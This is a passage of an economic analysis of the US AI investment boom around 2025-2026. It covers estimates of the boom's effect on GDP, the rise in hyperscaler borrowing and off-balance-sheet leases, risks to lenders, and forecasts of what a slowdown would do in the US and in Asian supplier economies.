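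### Other estimates of the boom's effect

Economists who use other methods mostly find larger effects. S&P Global estimated that GDP was about 0.5 percentage points larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been if AI-related spending had followed its 2011–2022 trend. Furman's estimate of the data centre effect was smaller, although it was for a date more than a year later, partly because S&P Global also counted software, research and power construction. S&P Global's comparison also seems to hold interest rates and other investment fixed.

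Oxford Economics estimated that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth in 2025 "through various channels", and expected a similar boost in 2026. Two such years would leave GDP about 0.8% higher, compared with Furman's estimate of 0.6% for data centres and share prices together. These two estimates are fairly close, given how differently forecasters define AI spending.

INSEE found that digital investment contributed 0.7 percentage points to US growth in 2025, about a third of the total. Like Wood's figure, this is an accounting contribution rather than a counterfactual estimate.

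*The data center dilemma*, from Columbia Business School, says in its headline that the US could "be in a recession" without data centres, a claim Bivens rejected for early 2025. Without the boom, the economy would have shrunk in the year to mid-2026 only if AI had added more than 2.3% to GDP in those twelve months. That is nearly four times the effect Furman found for data centres and share prices together over more than two years.

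## Borrowing data and the risks to lenders

A server adds the same amount to GDP whether its buyer pays with profits or with borrowed money. But a company that depends on bonds, unlike one that pays with its own cash, may have to stop building when investors no longer want to lend.

The hyperscalers borrowed very little for AI until 2025. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift from cash flow to debt. By Wood's count, hyperscalers had raised $223 billion in bonds in 2026 by early September, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Alphabet alone raised $29 billion in August, according to the Free Press Journal.

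The surge began a few months earlier than the calendar-year totals suggest. IESE Insight, a Spanish business school's magazine, lists bond sales of $18 billion by Oracle in September 2025, $30 billion by Meta in October and $25 billion by Alphabet in November. Together they equal about two thirds of Wood's total for the year.

### Why the debt counts differ

Wood counts bonds from five hyperscalers. Michael Cembalest, a JPMorgan strategist, added Nvidia and the debt of separate project companies whose rent the big firms ultimately guarantee. *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026) puts the resulting total at about $320 billion.

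Broader counts include smaller and weaker borrowers, such as data centre developers and neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI computing power). The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) put the technology sector's borrowing at around $500 billion in the first nine months of the year. Morgan Stanley, using a broader definition than Goldman Sachs, forecast nearly $570 billion for the full year, according to dwealth.news' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt*.

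The Federal Reserve's count is the largest, at more than $680 billion by October for all debt tied to "advanced computing". According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed counts public bond sales and Rule 144A securities, which companies sell privately to large institutions that can then trade them. It leaves out Section 4(a)(2) placements, which go directly to a few investors, so even the largest count misses some private lending.

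| Who counted | Amount | Whose debt | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | $223 billion | Five hyperscalers, bonds only | To early September |
| Bank of England | Over $305 billion | Hyperscalers, bonds only | Full year, forecast |
| Cembalest | $320 billion | Five hyperscalers and Nvidia, with project companies they stand behind | To early September |
| The Straits Times | About $500 billion | Technology sector | January to September |
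| Morgan Stanley | Nearly $570 billion | AI-related borrowers, broadly defined | Full year, forecast |
| Market estimate in EconoTimes | $599 billion | AI-related borrowers | 2026 |
| Federal Reserve | Over $680 billion | Anyone borrowing for advanced computing, except through some private deals | To October |

The 2025 baseline also depends on which companies are counted. Fortune's *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* reports that Moody's Analytics counted nearly $300 billion of bonds from all technology companies that year, almost three times Wood's figure for the hyperscalers.

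Estimates of AI's share of the bond market depend on what they count. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed attributes about 31% of this year's investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies to advanced computing, up from less than 6% in 2023. (Investment-grade borrowers are those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default.) The Bank of England's estimate is about 8%, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), but it counts only hyperscalers and compares them with investment-grade bonds worldwide.

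### How much of the spending is borrowed

Klein's capex figures allow a rough comparison with bonds over the same months. If his six companies' annualised capex rose steadily from a third of a trillion dollars at the start of 2025 to $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, they spent about $450 billion in 2025 and about $550 billion in the first eight months of 2026:

2025: $108 billion ÷ $450 billion = 24%

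January to August 2026: $223 billion ÷ $550 billion = 41%

These ratios are slightly low, because Klein's list includes SpaceX and Wood's probably doesn't. Analysts' forecasts give a similar result. According to *Jefferies警告“2008时刻”*, 龙's Chinese account of Wood's autumn report, analysts expect four hyperscalers to spend $723 billion in 2026. Adding about $56 billion for Oracle and taking two thirds of the total gives $520 billion, a ratio of 43%.

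But it would be wrong to conclude that debt paid for two fifths of the data centres. Some of the new bonds replaced old ones, and companies don't keep bond money in a separate account for servers. A St. Louis Fed paper avoids the refinancing problem by using net borrowing, which subtracts repayments. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) gives quarterly averages for large data centre builders, covering roughly late 2024 to mid-2026:

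| Money coming in | Per quarter | Money going out | Per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $197.5 billion | Investment | $196.4 billion |
| Net borrowing | $30.2 billion | Dividends and share buybacks | $26.9 billion |
| | | Added to cash holdings | $4.3 billion |

The companies' net borrowing was about 15% of their investment. Their cash from operations was enough to cover that investment, so one could just as accurately say they borrowed to pay for dividends and buybacks. If they had stopped those payouts, they could have built nearly everything without new debt.

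By the middle of 2026, it was becoming harder for large technology companies to fund capex from their own cash. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, fell at four hyperscalers from $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Analysts expected it to reach −$13 billion in the third. Oracle's capex was already $55.7 billion against $32 billion of cash from operations, so it had to find 43% of its capex elsewhere. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England expected about half of AI spending to need outside finance, mostly debt.

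Analysts expect the four hyperscalers' capex to rise by another $270 billion in 2027, to $993 billion. With free cash flow close to zero, that money has to come from higher operating cash flow, lenders or shareholders. If lenders withdrew, the hyperscalers could probably keep spending at close to the current level, but they would struggle to increase it. AI's contribution to growth comes from increases in spending, so it depends on credit more than the level of spending does.

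AI investment may have become more sensitive to interest rates. In Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026), Chinn applies the theory that companies turn to outside finance only after using up their own cash, which is the cheapest source of money. As long as hyperscalers had enough cash, rising bond yields hardly affected them. Now a rise in yields makes the next data centre more expensive.

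### Leases and project companies

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, projects that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecoms booms took in their time, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. Furman's figure for late 2026 was 2.5% of GDP, though Van Nieuwerburgh also includes power systems.

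His projection works out to about $1.3 trillion a year. The data centre builders in the St. Louis Fed paper earned about $790 billion a year from operations. Their earnings will probably grow, but even a large increase would leave a large gap. Builders have begun to fill it with financing that doesn't appear as debt in the hyperscalers' accounts, so Van Nieuwerburgh's work raises questions about transparency as well as risk.

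The Fed examined these arrangements for the first time in November 2026, at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Lichtenberg reports that the seven companies had roughly $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets. They also had more than $1 trillion of signed leases that hadn't begun, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a customer to pay even if it doesn't use the service.

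A lease appears on a company's balance sheet only when it begins. Suppose Meta agrees to rent a data centre for 15 years at $400 million a year, starting when the developer finishes it in 2028. Meta has committed to paying $6 billion, but none of it appears on its balance sheet until 2028. At a 6% interest rate, the payments would be worth about $3.9 billion when the lease begins, because money due in 2042 is worth much less than money due in 2028. The Fed adds up the full payments without this discount and warns against comparing the $3 trillion directly with debt.

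Moody's found that five hyperscalers had $662 billion of leases that hadn't begun as of February 2026, up from $152 billion at the end of 2023.

A developer can borrow against such a lease. It sets up a separate project company, called a special purpose vehicle, which shows lenders the hyperscaler's promised rent and raises, say, $8 billion of the $10 billion it needs. Lenders will lend to a small, new company because a rich tenant will pay the rent. The tenant may also guarantee the building's residual value, which means covering part of the loss if the tenant leaves early and the building sells for less than expected.

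The Fed notes that strong companies can support weaker projects this way "without having an immediate, direct effect on" their own balance sheets. The data centre still counts towards GDP as the project company's investment, but not towards the hyperscalers' capex. *The economics of the AI boom*, an analysis on a personal website, estimates that including this kind of finance raises 2026 spending by about a fifth, to $786 billion, though the amount is uncertain.

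### Private credit, data centre securities and neocloud loans

Some project companies borrow from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly and rarely publish the terms. The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt tied to advanced computing is outstanding, but it can't say how much private lending there is in addition.

Others turn rent into securities. A bank or developer pools the rent from several data centres and sells bonds backed by it. Investors in the safest bonds get paid first, while those in the riskiest take the first losses in return for higher interest. According to the Fed, life insurers, high-yield bond funds and business development companies (investment funds that mostly lend to smaller firms) hold much of the riskier debt.

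Neoclouds are usually the weakest borrowers. They buy GPUs with borrowed money, offer the same GPUs as collateral, and repay the loan with rent from AI companies. Some have had to pay more than 9% interest. Alex Altmann, a Barclays strategist, said in October that smaller neoclouds were already finding it hard to borrow and that many investors were ignoring this warning. *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 60% of investors in a Barclays survey saw AI financing as a problem.

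GPU makers sometimes guarantee the resale value of the collateral, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) describes. This works well when one customer fails and others want its chips, but badly when demand for AI computing falls everywhere, because the chip maker would then have to pay out on many guarantees just as its own sales were falling.

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, project companies, private credit funds and the utilities that supply them. That total is a poor guide to likely losses because it includes ordinary lending to some of the safest companies in the world. The Fed still calls the banking system sound and resilient. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, is more worried that investors wouldn't know who held the risk, which he said could make a sell-off worse.

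### Wood's case that credit will end the boom

In his autumn report, Wood argued that the AI boom would end when lenders stopped financing it, and compared it to the housing boom before 2008. The report lists four worrying facts:

- Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had $2.34 trillion of signed contracts for services they hadn't yet delivered at the end of June 2026, up 186% in a year.
- OpenAI and Anthropic, both unprofitable, owed about half of it.
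- The annual profits of four hyperscalers rose by $222 billion, to $581 billion, while "other" income, mostly paper gains on stakes in private companies, rose by $224 billion.
- Investors had begun to demand more interest from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

Wood describes the contracts as concentrated, unsecured loans to tenants that are still burning cash. Jefferies analysts estimate that the two AI labs supplied about 45% of Google Cloud's revenue and 25% of Microsoft Azure's in the second quarter.

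A contract for future services is not a loan. Suppose OpenAI agrees to buy $50 billion of computing over five years, and a cloud company spends $25 billion on servers to supply it. If OpenAI fails after paying $10 billion, the cloud company loses $40 billion of future sales, but it never lent OpenAI that money. It stands to lose the part of the $25 billion that it hasn't recovered and can't earn back by renting the servers to somebody else. That could still be a lot, because if one of the two largest labs collapsed, few others would probably want more servers at the time.

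The cloud companies also differ in how well they could absorb such a loss. Alphabet and Microsoft have large businesses in advertising and software. Oracle has $125 billion of debt and much less cash coming in, and neoclouds have even fewer resources to cover a loss. Wood's argument is most convincing for Oracle and the neoclouds.

### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay

Half of $2.34 trillion is $1.17 trillion. Assuming the contracts last seven years on average, the two labs have promised to pay about $170 billion a year between them. According to an article that Rijo links to, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $33 billion at an annual rate. Both labs would have to increase their revenue several times over, or keep raising money from investors, to meet their commitments.

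Anthropic applied to list its shares in late October. Selling shares is a sensible way for an unprofitable company to pay for computing, since shareholders bear the losses if its plans fail. A share sale would reduce the risk to the cloud companies and their lenders, though it would not reduce the commitments themselves. OpenAI's position looks similar on Wood's account, since neither company yet earns enough to cover its costs.

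Wood also expects cheap Chinese models to take much of the labs' business. He cites data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. In the last full week of September, leading Chinese models processed 76 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write), and leading American ones 14 trillion. Average token prices had fallen by 52% since May.

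OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than most businesses do, and large customers often buy directly from the labs, so its data likely exaggerate how much of the market Chinese models have won. Lower prices won't necessarily reduce revenue if customers use enough additional tokens. Still, the contracts depend on the labs earning far more than they do now, and price competition makes that less likely.

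### Paper profits and circular payments

Wood concludes that paper gains explain all of the hyperscalers' profit growth. His most striking evidence is that the gains, at $224 billion, nearly match the $222 billion increase in profits. The conclusion is only slightly too strong. If the profit increase is measured after tax, as company profits usually are, the gains should be too. At the 21% US corporate tax rate, $224 billion becomes about $177 billion, or 80% of the increase.

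Wood adds that reported earnings per share of large US companies grew by 18% a year over three years, while non-financial companies' profits in the national accounts grew by 5%. The gap was last this wide at the peak of the dotcom bubble. Part of the gap exists because BEA's measure of profits excludes capital gains by design.

Paper gains matter less to lenders than to shareholders, because a company can't pay interest with a higher estimate of what its Anthropic shares are worth. It can pay interest with cash from operations, which excludes these gains. The problem Wood identified therefore doesn't affect the St. Louis Fed's cash figures.

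If a hyperscaler buys $10 billion of shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends the money on the hyperscaler's cloud services, the hyperscaler records the share purchase as an investment and the cloud payment as income. Its cash from operations rises by $10 billion even though the money was its own. Its free cash flow rises too, because that measure subtracts capex but not share purchases. The hyperscalers' cash flow is therefore somewhat weaker than it looks, and some of the borrowing may have gone into the labs rather than into buildings.

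### How long the chips last

Sceptics of the boom often assume that an AI chip stays useful for only three or four years, but the large cloud companies have generally spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts. Spreading the cost of $100 billion of servers over four years instead of six would raise the annual expense from $16.7 billion to $25 billion, cutting yearly profits by $8.3 billion before tax.

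Chips usually still work after four years, but they lose value because newer ones do more calculations with the same electricity. An old chip can still earn money while computing power is scarce, so its useful life depends on demand. This makes it hard for a lender to predict what the chips will be worth as collateral.

Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, argues that private credit funds are lending against collateral with "a short clock". Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion to buy GPUs and repays $200 million of it each year. After three years it owes $400 million. If it then failed and the chips were worth only a fifth of what they cost, the lender would recover $200 million by selling them and lose the remaining $200 million.

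A hyperscaler with a 30-year bond has a milder version of the same mismatch, because its lenders rely on the whole company for repayment rather than on the chips. It will have to replace the chips perhaps six times before the bond matures, using other income if the data centre earns less than expected.

### What the hyperscalers' finances say in reply

The Bank of England warned about AI share prices in December 2025, but its governor, Andrew Bailey, pointed out that AI companies had positive cash flows, unlike many in the dotcom era, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. Fortune reported that Fed staff were also relaxed about the debt in early 2026 and worried more about share prices.

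The St. Louis Fed paper offers some support for that view. Large technology companies' debt fell from nearly 30% of their assets in 2023 to about 25% in early 2026, while other listed companies stayed near 34%. However, the ratio excludes leases that haven't begun, and unrealized gains on AI labs lower it by raising asset values. The chip makers in the study are in a much stronger position, having earned almost twice what they invested and repaid more debt than they took on.

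Credit ratings are mostly reassuring as well. EconoTimes estimates investment-grade AI bonds at $368 billion in 2026, more than half of even the broadest count. *The economics of the AI boom* classes only about 8% of this year's borrowing as high-yield, or "junk". Much of the rest seems to have no public rating, which makes it harder to judge.

AI debt is too small for a close comparison with 2008. US households owed more than $10 trillion on their mortgages in 2007, or about 70% of GDP, while public AI debt is $1.1 trillion, or a little over 3% of current GDP. The Fed instead compares the data centre boom with the telecoms boom of the 1990s, and notes that strong cash flows had held down the hyperscalers' borrowing until this year. Telecoms investors lost heavily when that boom ended, but no banking crisis like that of 2008 followed.

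Bailey's reply is weaker now than when he made it, because free cash flow has almost disappeared. The share of the Fed's market contacts who named AI as a leading risk to the financial system rose from half in the spring to 87% by the autumn. There were only 23 contacts, so these figures are a rough guide to opinion.

### Credit spreads

A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays over government bonds of similar length. Wood reports that spreads for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose by 13 to 16 basis points between early June and his autumn report. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so an extra 15 basis points on all $223 billion of the year's bonds would cost about $335 million a year, which is far too little to change anyone's plans for a data centre.

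Investors were also still buying Meta's debt in October 2025, when they placed $125 billion of orders for its $30 billion bond sale. Meta paid 98 basis points over government bonds to borrow for 30 years. A year later it had to offer more than 7% on some debt, according to The Straits Times. Most of the increase in its borrowing costs probably reflects higher government bond yields rather than new doubts about Meta, because the ten-year government yield was above 5.3%.

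Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's November report, shows that across the whole market, spreads on investment-grade bonds had changed little and those on high-yield bonds had risen slightly. Both remained below their long-run medians. Wood was therefore right about three companies, but lenders in general had not become cautious.

Spreads can rise for a few heavy borrowers even when investors have little fear of default. Many bond funds limit how much they hold of any one company, and a fund that already owns plenty of Meta's bonds will want extra interest to buy more. Tiarsmith adds that hyperscalers have few old bonds coming due, so investors get little money back from them to reinvest, and each new sale has to attract new money.

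### Competition with the US Treasury

Many of these bonds last for decades, and the pension funds and insurers that want such bonds also buy long-term government debt. Cembalest compared the two by converting the technology companies' debt into ten-year equivalents, which give longer bonds more weight because their prices move more when interest rates change. A 30-year bond counts for roughly twice its face value. The total was $303 billion, about 68% of the Treasury's new long-term borrowing in 2026.

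In August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that AI companies issue medium-term bonds instead of long-term ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*. Its hosts were not convinced that AI was the main problem. Investors hold almost $32 trillion of tradable Treasury debt, so $303 billion is less than 1% of it, and the government runs a deficit of nearly $2 trillion a year. Cembalest's 68% figure is high partly because the Treasury borrows much of its money for shorter periods.

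The Dallas Fed describes two less direct ways that AI borrowing can affect long-term rates, besides the sale of long-term bonds. Borrowers with variable-rate private loans may use swaps to fix their interest payments, and the other party to the swap then holds a position much like a long-term bond. Technology companies may also crowd out banks and other financial companies, whose bonds tend to have shorter maturities.

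The Fed's past bond purchases give a rough idea of how much this borrowing could have raised yields. In 2010 and 2011 the Fed bought $600 billion of Treasury bonds, about 4% of GDP, and economists commonly estimated that this lowered ten-year yields by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points. Cembalest's figure of $303 billion is 0.9% of GDP in 2026. If extra supply raises yields as much, relative to GDP, as the Fed's purchases lowered them, that borrowing added about 0.04 points. The Fed's broader figure of $680 billion would imply about 0.1 points.

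Ten-year yields rose by more than a percentage point in the year to October 2026, to their highest level since 2002. On this estimate, the supply of AI debt explains less than a tenth of the rise. Inflation, high energy prices after the war with Iran, and the government deficit all contributed more. The estimate leaves out the boom's effect on growth and inflation, which also pushes rates up through the Fed's response.

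The Straits Times reports that Goldman Sachs expects technology companies to borrow $1.2 trillion in 2027. Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman, calls 2027 the real test and expects hyperscalers and chip makers alone to issue $340 billion of that kind of debt.

### The Bank of England's November warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It credits AI investment with supporting global growth, but warns that the financing now links so many companies, funds and banks that stress in one area is more likely to spread to others.

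The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' potential exposure is just over $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), this includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. The estimate is close to the Fed's total of about $3.8 trillion, even though the Bank includes SpaceX and the Fed includes Broadcom and Nvidia. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) stresses that the figure is not a forecast of losses. Most of the commitments pay for buildings and services that the companies expect to use.

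The Bank thinks the commitments could become a problem if investors lower their expectations for AI revenue, according to a Dow Jones story for Morningstar. Companies would still owe the rent and the guarantees, and investors who lost money on shares might have to sell government bonds and other assets to repay their own loans. So far the Bank has seen only limited effects on other markets, despite large swings in AI share prices.

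The Bank says only that demand for capital from AI "may be contributing" to higher real interest rates around the world. It attributes the rise in British government yields mainly to energy prices and resilient growth, which have led investors to expect higher central bank rates. The Bank expects AI companies to need even more outside finance in 2027. It is running an exercise on how private markets would behave under stress and plans to publish the full results in the second quarter of 2027.

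## Forecasts of what a slowdown would do

In January 2026, Wood wrote that "the macro vulnerability to a sudden collapse in AI capex is clear", because only household consumption had added more to growth in 2025, ChiniMandi reported. By September, he was warning that any slowdown in AI investment, not just a collapse, could expose vulnerabilities in the economy, according to the Free Press Journal. Neither article includes an estimate of the damage.

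In January Wood also expected investors to start questioning the returns on AI spending by the middle of the year. He was about right, since chip shares peaked in June. But the hyperscalers kept spending. The January note cited a forecast that four of them would spend $480 billion on AI in 2026, and analysts now expect total capital spending of $723 billion from four of them.

Tangermann's *Deutsche Bank Issues Grim Warning for AI Industry* quotes a similar argument made in 2025 by George Saravelos, head of foreign exchange research at Deutsche Bank. Saravelos wrote that the United States would be in or close to recession that year without technology spending, and that growth was coming from building AI capacity rather than from AI itself. He argued that investment "needs to remain parabolic" for technology to keep adding to growth, and called this "highly unlikely".

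### Why levelling off is enough

The contribution formula shows what Saravelos was getting at. Spending on computers, communications equipment and data centres is about 2.5% of GDP, so:

contribution to growth = 2.5% of GDP × growth rate of the spending

| Change in AI capex over the year | Contribution before subtracting imports | Contribution if 75% is imported |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 40% | +1.0 points | +0.25 points |
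| Stays level | 0 | 0 |
| Falls 20% | −0.5 points | −0.125 points |

If companies raised this spending by 40%, from $840 billion to about $1.18 trillion, and then spent the same amount the next year, the second year's spending would add nothing to growth. If everything else in the economy added 1.5 points a year, growth before subtracting imports would drop from 2.5% to 1.5%, even though companies were still buying a record number of servers and building data centres.

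If spending then fell by 20% from that higher level, growth would drop by about another 0.7 percentage points. Levelling off would therefore account for about 60% of the total slowdown, and the fall for about 40%. After subtracting imports, each of these effects on growth would be a quarter as large.

"Parabolic" is too strong, though, because spending only has to rise by a steady amount to keep its contribution to growth steady. To add one point every year, it has to rise by about 1% of GDP every year. That is an increase of 40% in the first year, but only 29% in the second and 22% in the third, because the starting amount is larger each time. Spending has to accelerate only if its contribution is to grow.

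### Capex plans for 2027

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) in *Financing the AI Buildout* puts the combined capex of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at more than $400 billion in 2025 and projects more than $800 billion in 2026. Forecasts of hyperscaler capex for 2027 start at around $1 trillion, according to Ma (2026) in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*. In August Goldman Sachs forecast about $1.1 trillion, according to 高 (2026) in *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？*.

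The companies' plans for 2027 already imply a smaller boost to growth. Their capital spending rose by about $400 billion in 2026 and would rise by $200 billion to $300 billion in 2027, so its contribution to growth would shrink by a quarter to a half even though spending would reach a record. If all the money were spent on projects in the United States and three quarters of it went to imports, the contribution would fall from about 0.3 percentage points to about 0.15 or 0.2. Both estimates are somewhat high because the companies also build abroad.

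Companies may not carry out their AI spending plans. Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics calculates that annual AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the spending. *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Apollo's Torsten Slok sees "zero financial payoff" from AI so far among large companies outside technology, and that he says they are starting to treat AI use as a cost to control.

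The economist Paul Krugman goes further and predicts in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* (2026) that the buildout Van Nieuwerburgh projects won't happen. He cites increasingly nervous lenders and local opposition. The cost of insuring the debt of several AI companies against default has soared since the summer, most of all for the neocloud CoreWeave. New York State has introduced a one-year moratorium on large new data centres, and Oracle has repeatedly failed to get permits for a gas pipeline to power its huge project in New Mexico.

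### Forecasts for the United States

Furman expects the end of the boom to roughly reverse its effects, but faster. If the data centre boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. He describes this as "nothing resembling a recession". The total of 0.75% is slightly more than the 0.6% he thinks the boom had added by the third quarter of 2026, presumably because AI spending was still rising.

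This follows because FRB/US, the Fed's model, is nearly symmetric, so losing a trillion dollars of share wealth lowers spending by about as much as gaining it raised spending. Furman leaves open whether this prediction is right. There is good reason to doubt it, because a bust can cause new bankruptcies and a boom doesn't undo old ones.

Redwood of Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall by about 10% in 2028. She estimates that higher AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to US growth last year, so the slowdown would remove about that much, and the fall in 2028 might take another 0.1% off GDP. Applying the plateau arithmetic to the 2028 fall gives nearly the same answer. If AI capex is 3% of GDP by then and three quarters of it is imported, a 10% fall would reduce GDP by 0.075%.

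Redwood thinks a fall in share prices would have a larger effect. Ma reports her estimate that the past year's rally raised GDP by about 0.4% and that a sell-off would cause a drag of similar size. Redwood expects the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to end 2027 about 17% below its October 2026 peak. Even if the 0.3% and 0.4% drags came in the same year, an economy that would otherwise have grown by 2.5% would still grow by nearly 2%. She forecasts slower growth in 2028 but no major downturn, and notes that a fall in capital spending alone has not usually caused a recession.

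Her colleague Stephen Brown argues that the adjustment could be gradual because data centres take a long time to build. Work already under way can continue after companies stop planning new sites, provided that customers keep buying AI services. Technology companies have also hired few people during the boom, so they have fewer jobs to cut. Both points appear in EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

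JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley forecast that US growth will slow from 2.6% in 2026 to between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026). They expect AI investment to return to a more normal growth rate rather than collapse. JPMorgan's Michael Feroli thinks AI's boost to demand may have peaked in 2026 but that cheaper petrol and other factors will partly make up for it, as 财联社's *AI热潮今年已见顶？* (2026) reported. Aditya Bhave's team at Bank of America thinks AI capex could push up wages and inflation if it keeps growing at double-digit rates, but that a sudden collapse would hit shares, consumption and jobs together.

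Goldman's Jan Hatzius also expects the boost to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. AI investment would keep rising, but by less each year as a share of GDP. He expects the extra consumer spending from gains in AI stocks to fade at the same time, along with the support from a 2025 tax change that lets companies write off equipment immediately. If AI stocks keep falling, the extra consumer spending would fade faster.

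| Forecaster | What happens to AI | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | The data centre boom ends and AI share gains disappear | US growth lower by 0.5 points, then 0.25 points |
| Redwood | Capex slows in 2027 and falls 10% in 2028; shares fall | 0.3 points from the slowdown, 0.1% from the fall, about 0.4% from shares |
| Hatzius | Investment rises more slowly | Loss of some or all of a wealth effect worth 0.25% of GDP, plus weaker capex growth |
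| Three large banks | Capex growth returns to normal | US growth of 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027 |
| IMF | AI disappoints, capex drops sharply and markets fall worldwide | About 1.2% of world output lost over two years |
| AMRO | AI investment growth returns to its 2024 rate | Growth of 2.5% in East and Southeast Asia in 2027 |

The American forecasts agree more than one would expect of forecasts made separately. Most of them assume that imports would absorb much of the shock and that a lower stock market would reduce GDP by only a few tenths of a percent. If either assumption is wrong, several of the forecasts will be wrong too. Economists also have a poor record of predicting recessions, so their agreement that none is coming is fairly weak evidence.

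### The world economy and Asian suppliers

When an American company cancels an order for Taiwanese servers, US GDP barely changes, but Taiwan loses production. Redwood expects the slowdown to lower real growth in 2027 by about 3 percentage points in Taiwan, ten times the American loss, and by 1 point in South Korea, with a further drag in 2028. As evidence of how dependent the suppliers have become, 高 reports that South Korea's exports in July 2026 were 62.9% higher than a year earlier, and that chips and computer equipment made up more than 80% of the increase.

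The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, ran a scenario in which global AI investment keeps rising but its growth slows to the 2024 rate. The region's economic growth would fall to 2.5% in 2027, compared with AMRO's forecast of 4.1% for 2026. Excluding the pandemic, that would be the region's weakest growth since the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

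The International Monetary Fund's scenario is harsher. In it, investors conclude that AI won't raise productivity as much as they hoped, technology companies cut capital spending sharply, and prices of many kinds of assets fall. The world loses about 1.2% of output over two years, a larger proportion than Furman estimates for the United States, where most of the spending takes place. The main difference is that the IMF assumes investors also retreat from risky assets in general, while Furman reverses only the spending and the gains in AI stocks.

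### The technology bust of 2000–2001

The best historical case is the end of the dotcom and telecoms boom. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell by 78% from its peak in March 2000 to its low in October 2002, and the S&P 500 fell by about half. American business spending on information processing equipment and software fell by roughly 15% between 2000 and 2002, a total decline equal to about 0.7% of GDP.

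The recession was short and shallow, lasting from March to November 2001, and GDP in 2001 was still about 1% higher than in 2000. But growth had been about 4% in 2000, so it fell by about three percentage points in a year. The fall in technology spending was far too small to account for that directly. The economy also lost the growth that earlier increases in this spending had added, and companies cut other investment and ran down their inventories. Unemployment rose from 3.9% at the end of 2000 to 6.3% in mid-2003, long after GDP had recovered.

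In *Could an AI Spending Crunch Cause a Recession?* (2026), Preston Caldwell of Morningstar argues that the shock to demand from an AI bust would probably be small enough for the Fed to offset with lower interest rates. If it couldn't, he thinks the worst case would be a mild recession like that of 2001.

There are several problems with the comparison, and they don't all point the same way:

- American factories made more of the equipment in the dotcom boom, as Neil Shearing of Capital Economics points out. The same cut in spending would therefore cost fewer American jobs today.
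- In 2001 the Fed cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year. In late 2026 it is raising rates because inflation is too high.
- House building kept growing through the 2001 recession. It is now weak, so it can't cushion the economy by merely carrying on, though it has more room to recover.

An AI bust would also leave behind shorter-lived assets than the dotcom bust did. Jefferies notes that fibre-optic cable lasts about 25 years, compared with three to four for AI chips. After the dotcom bust, unused cable made broadband cheap and online shopping took off. An AI bust could similarly make it very cheap to run AI models, and Wood's team thinks this could increase demand. But companies would have only a few years to find uses for the chips before they became obsolete.

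Short-lived chips also help keep spending up. Cloud companies have to replace worn-out or outdated servers to keep their customers, whereas a telecoms company that had laid too much cable could stop buying for years. This is one reason Redwood thinks capex could stay fairly high even after it falls.

### What could make it worse

The forecasts depend heavily on how far shares fall. Mitra and Rapach examined drops of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500 and projected substantial declines in consumption. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose households hold $60 trillion of shares, directly and through funds, and that all of it falls in line with the index. The table uses the two rival estimates of the wealth effect, 2.7 cents and 1 cent on the dollar:

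| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Lost spending at 2.7 cents | Lost spending at 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
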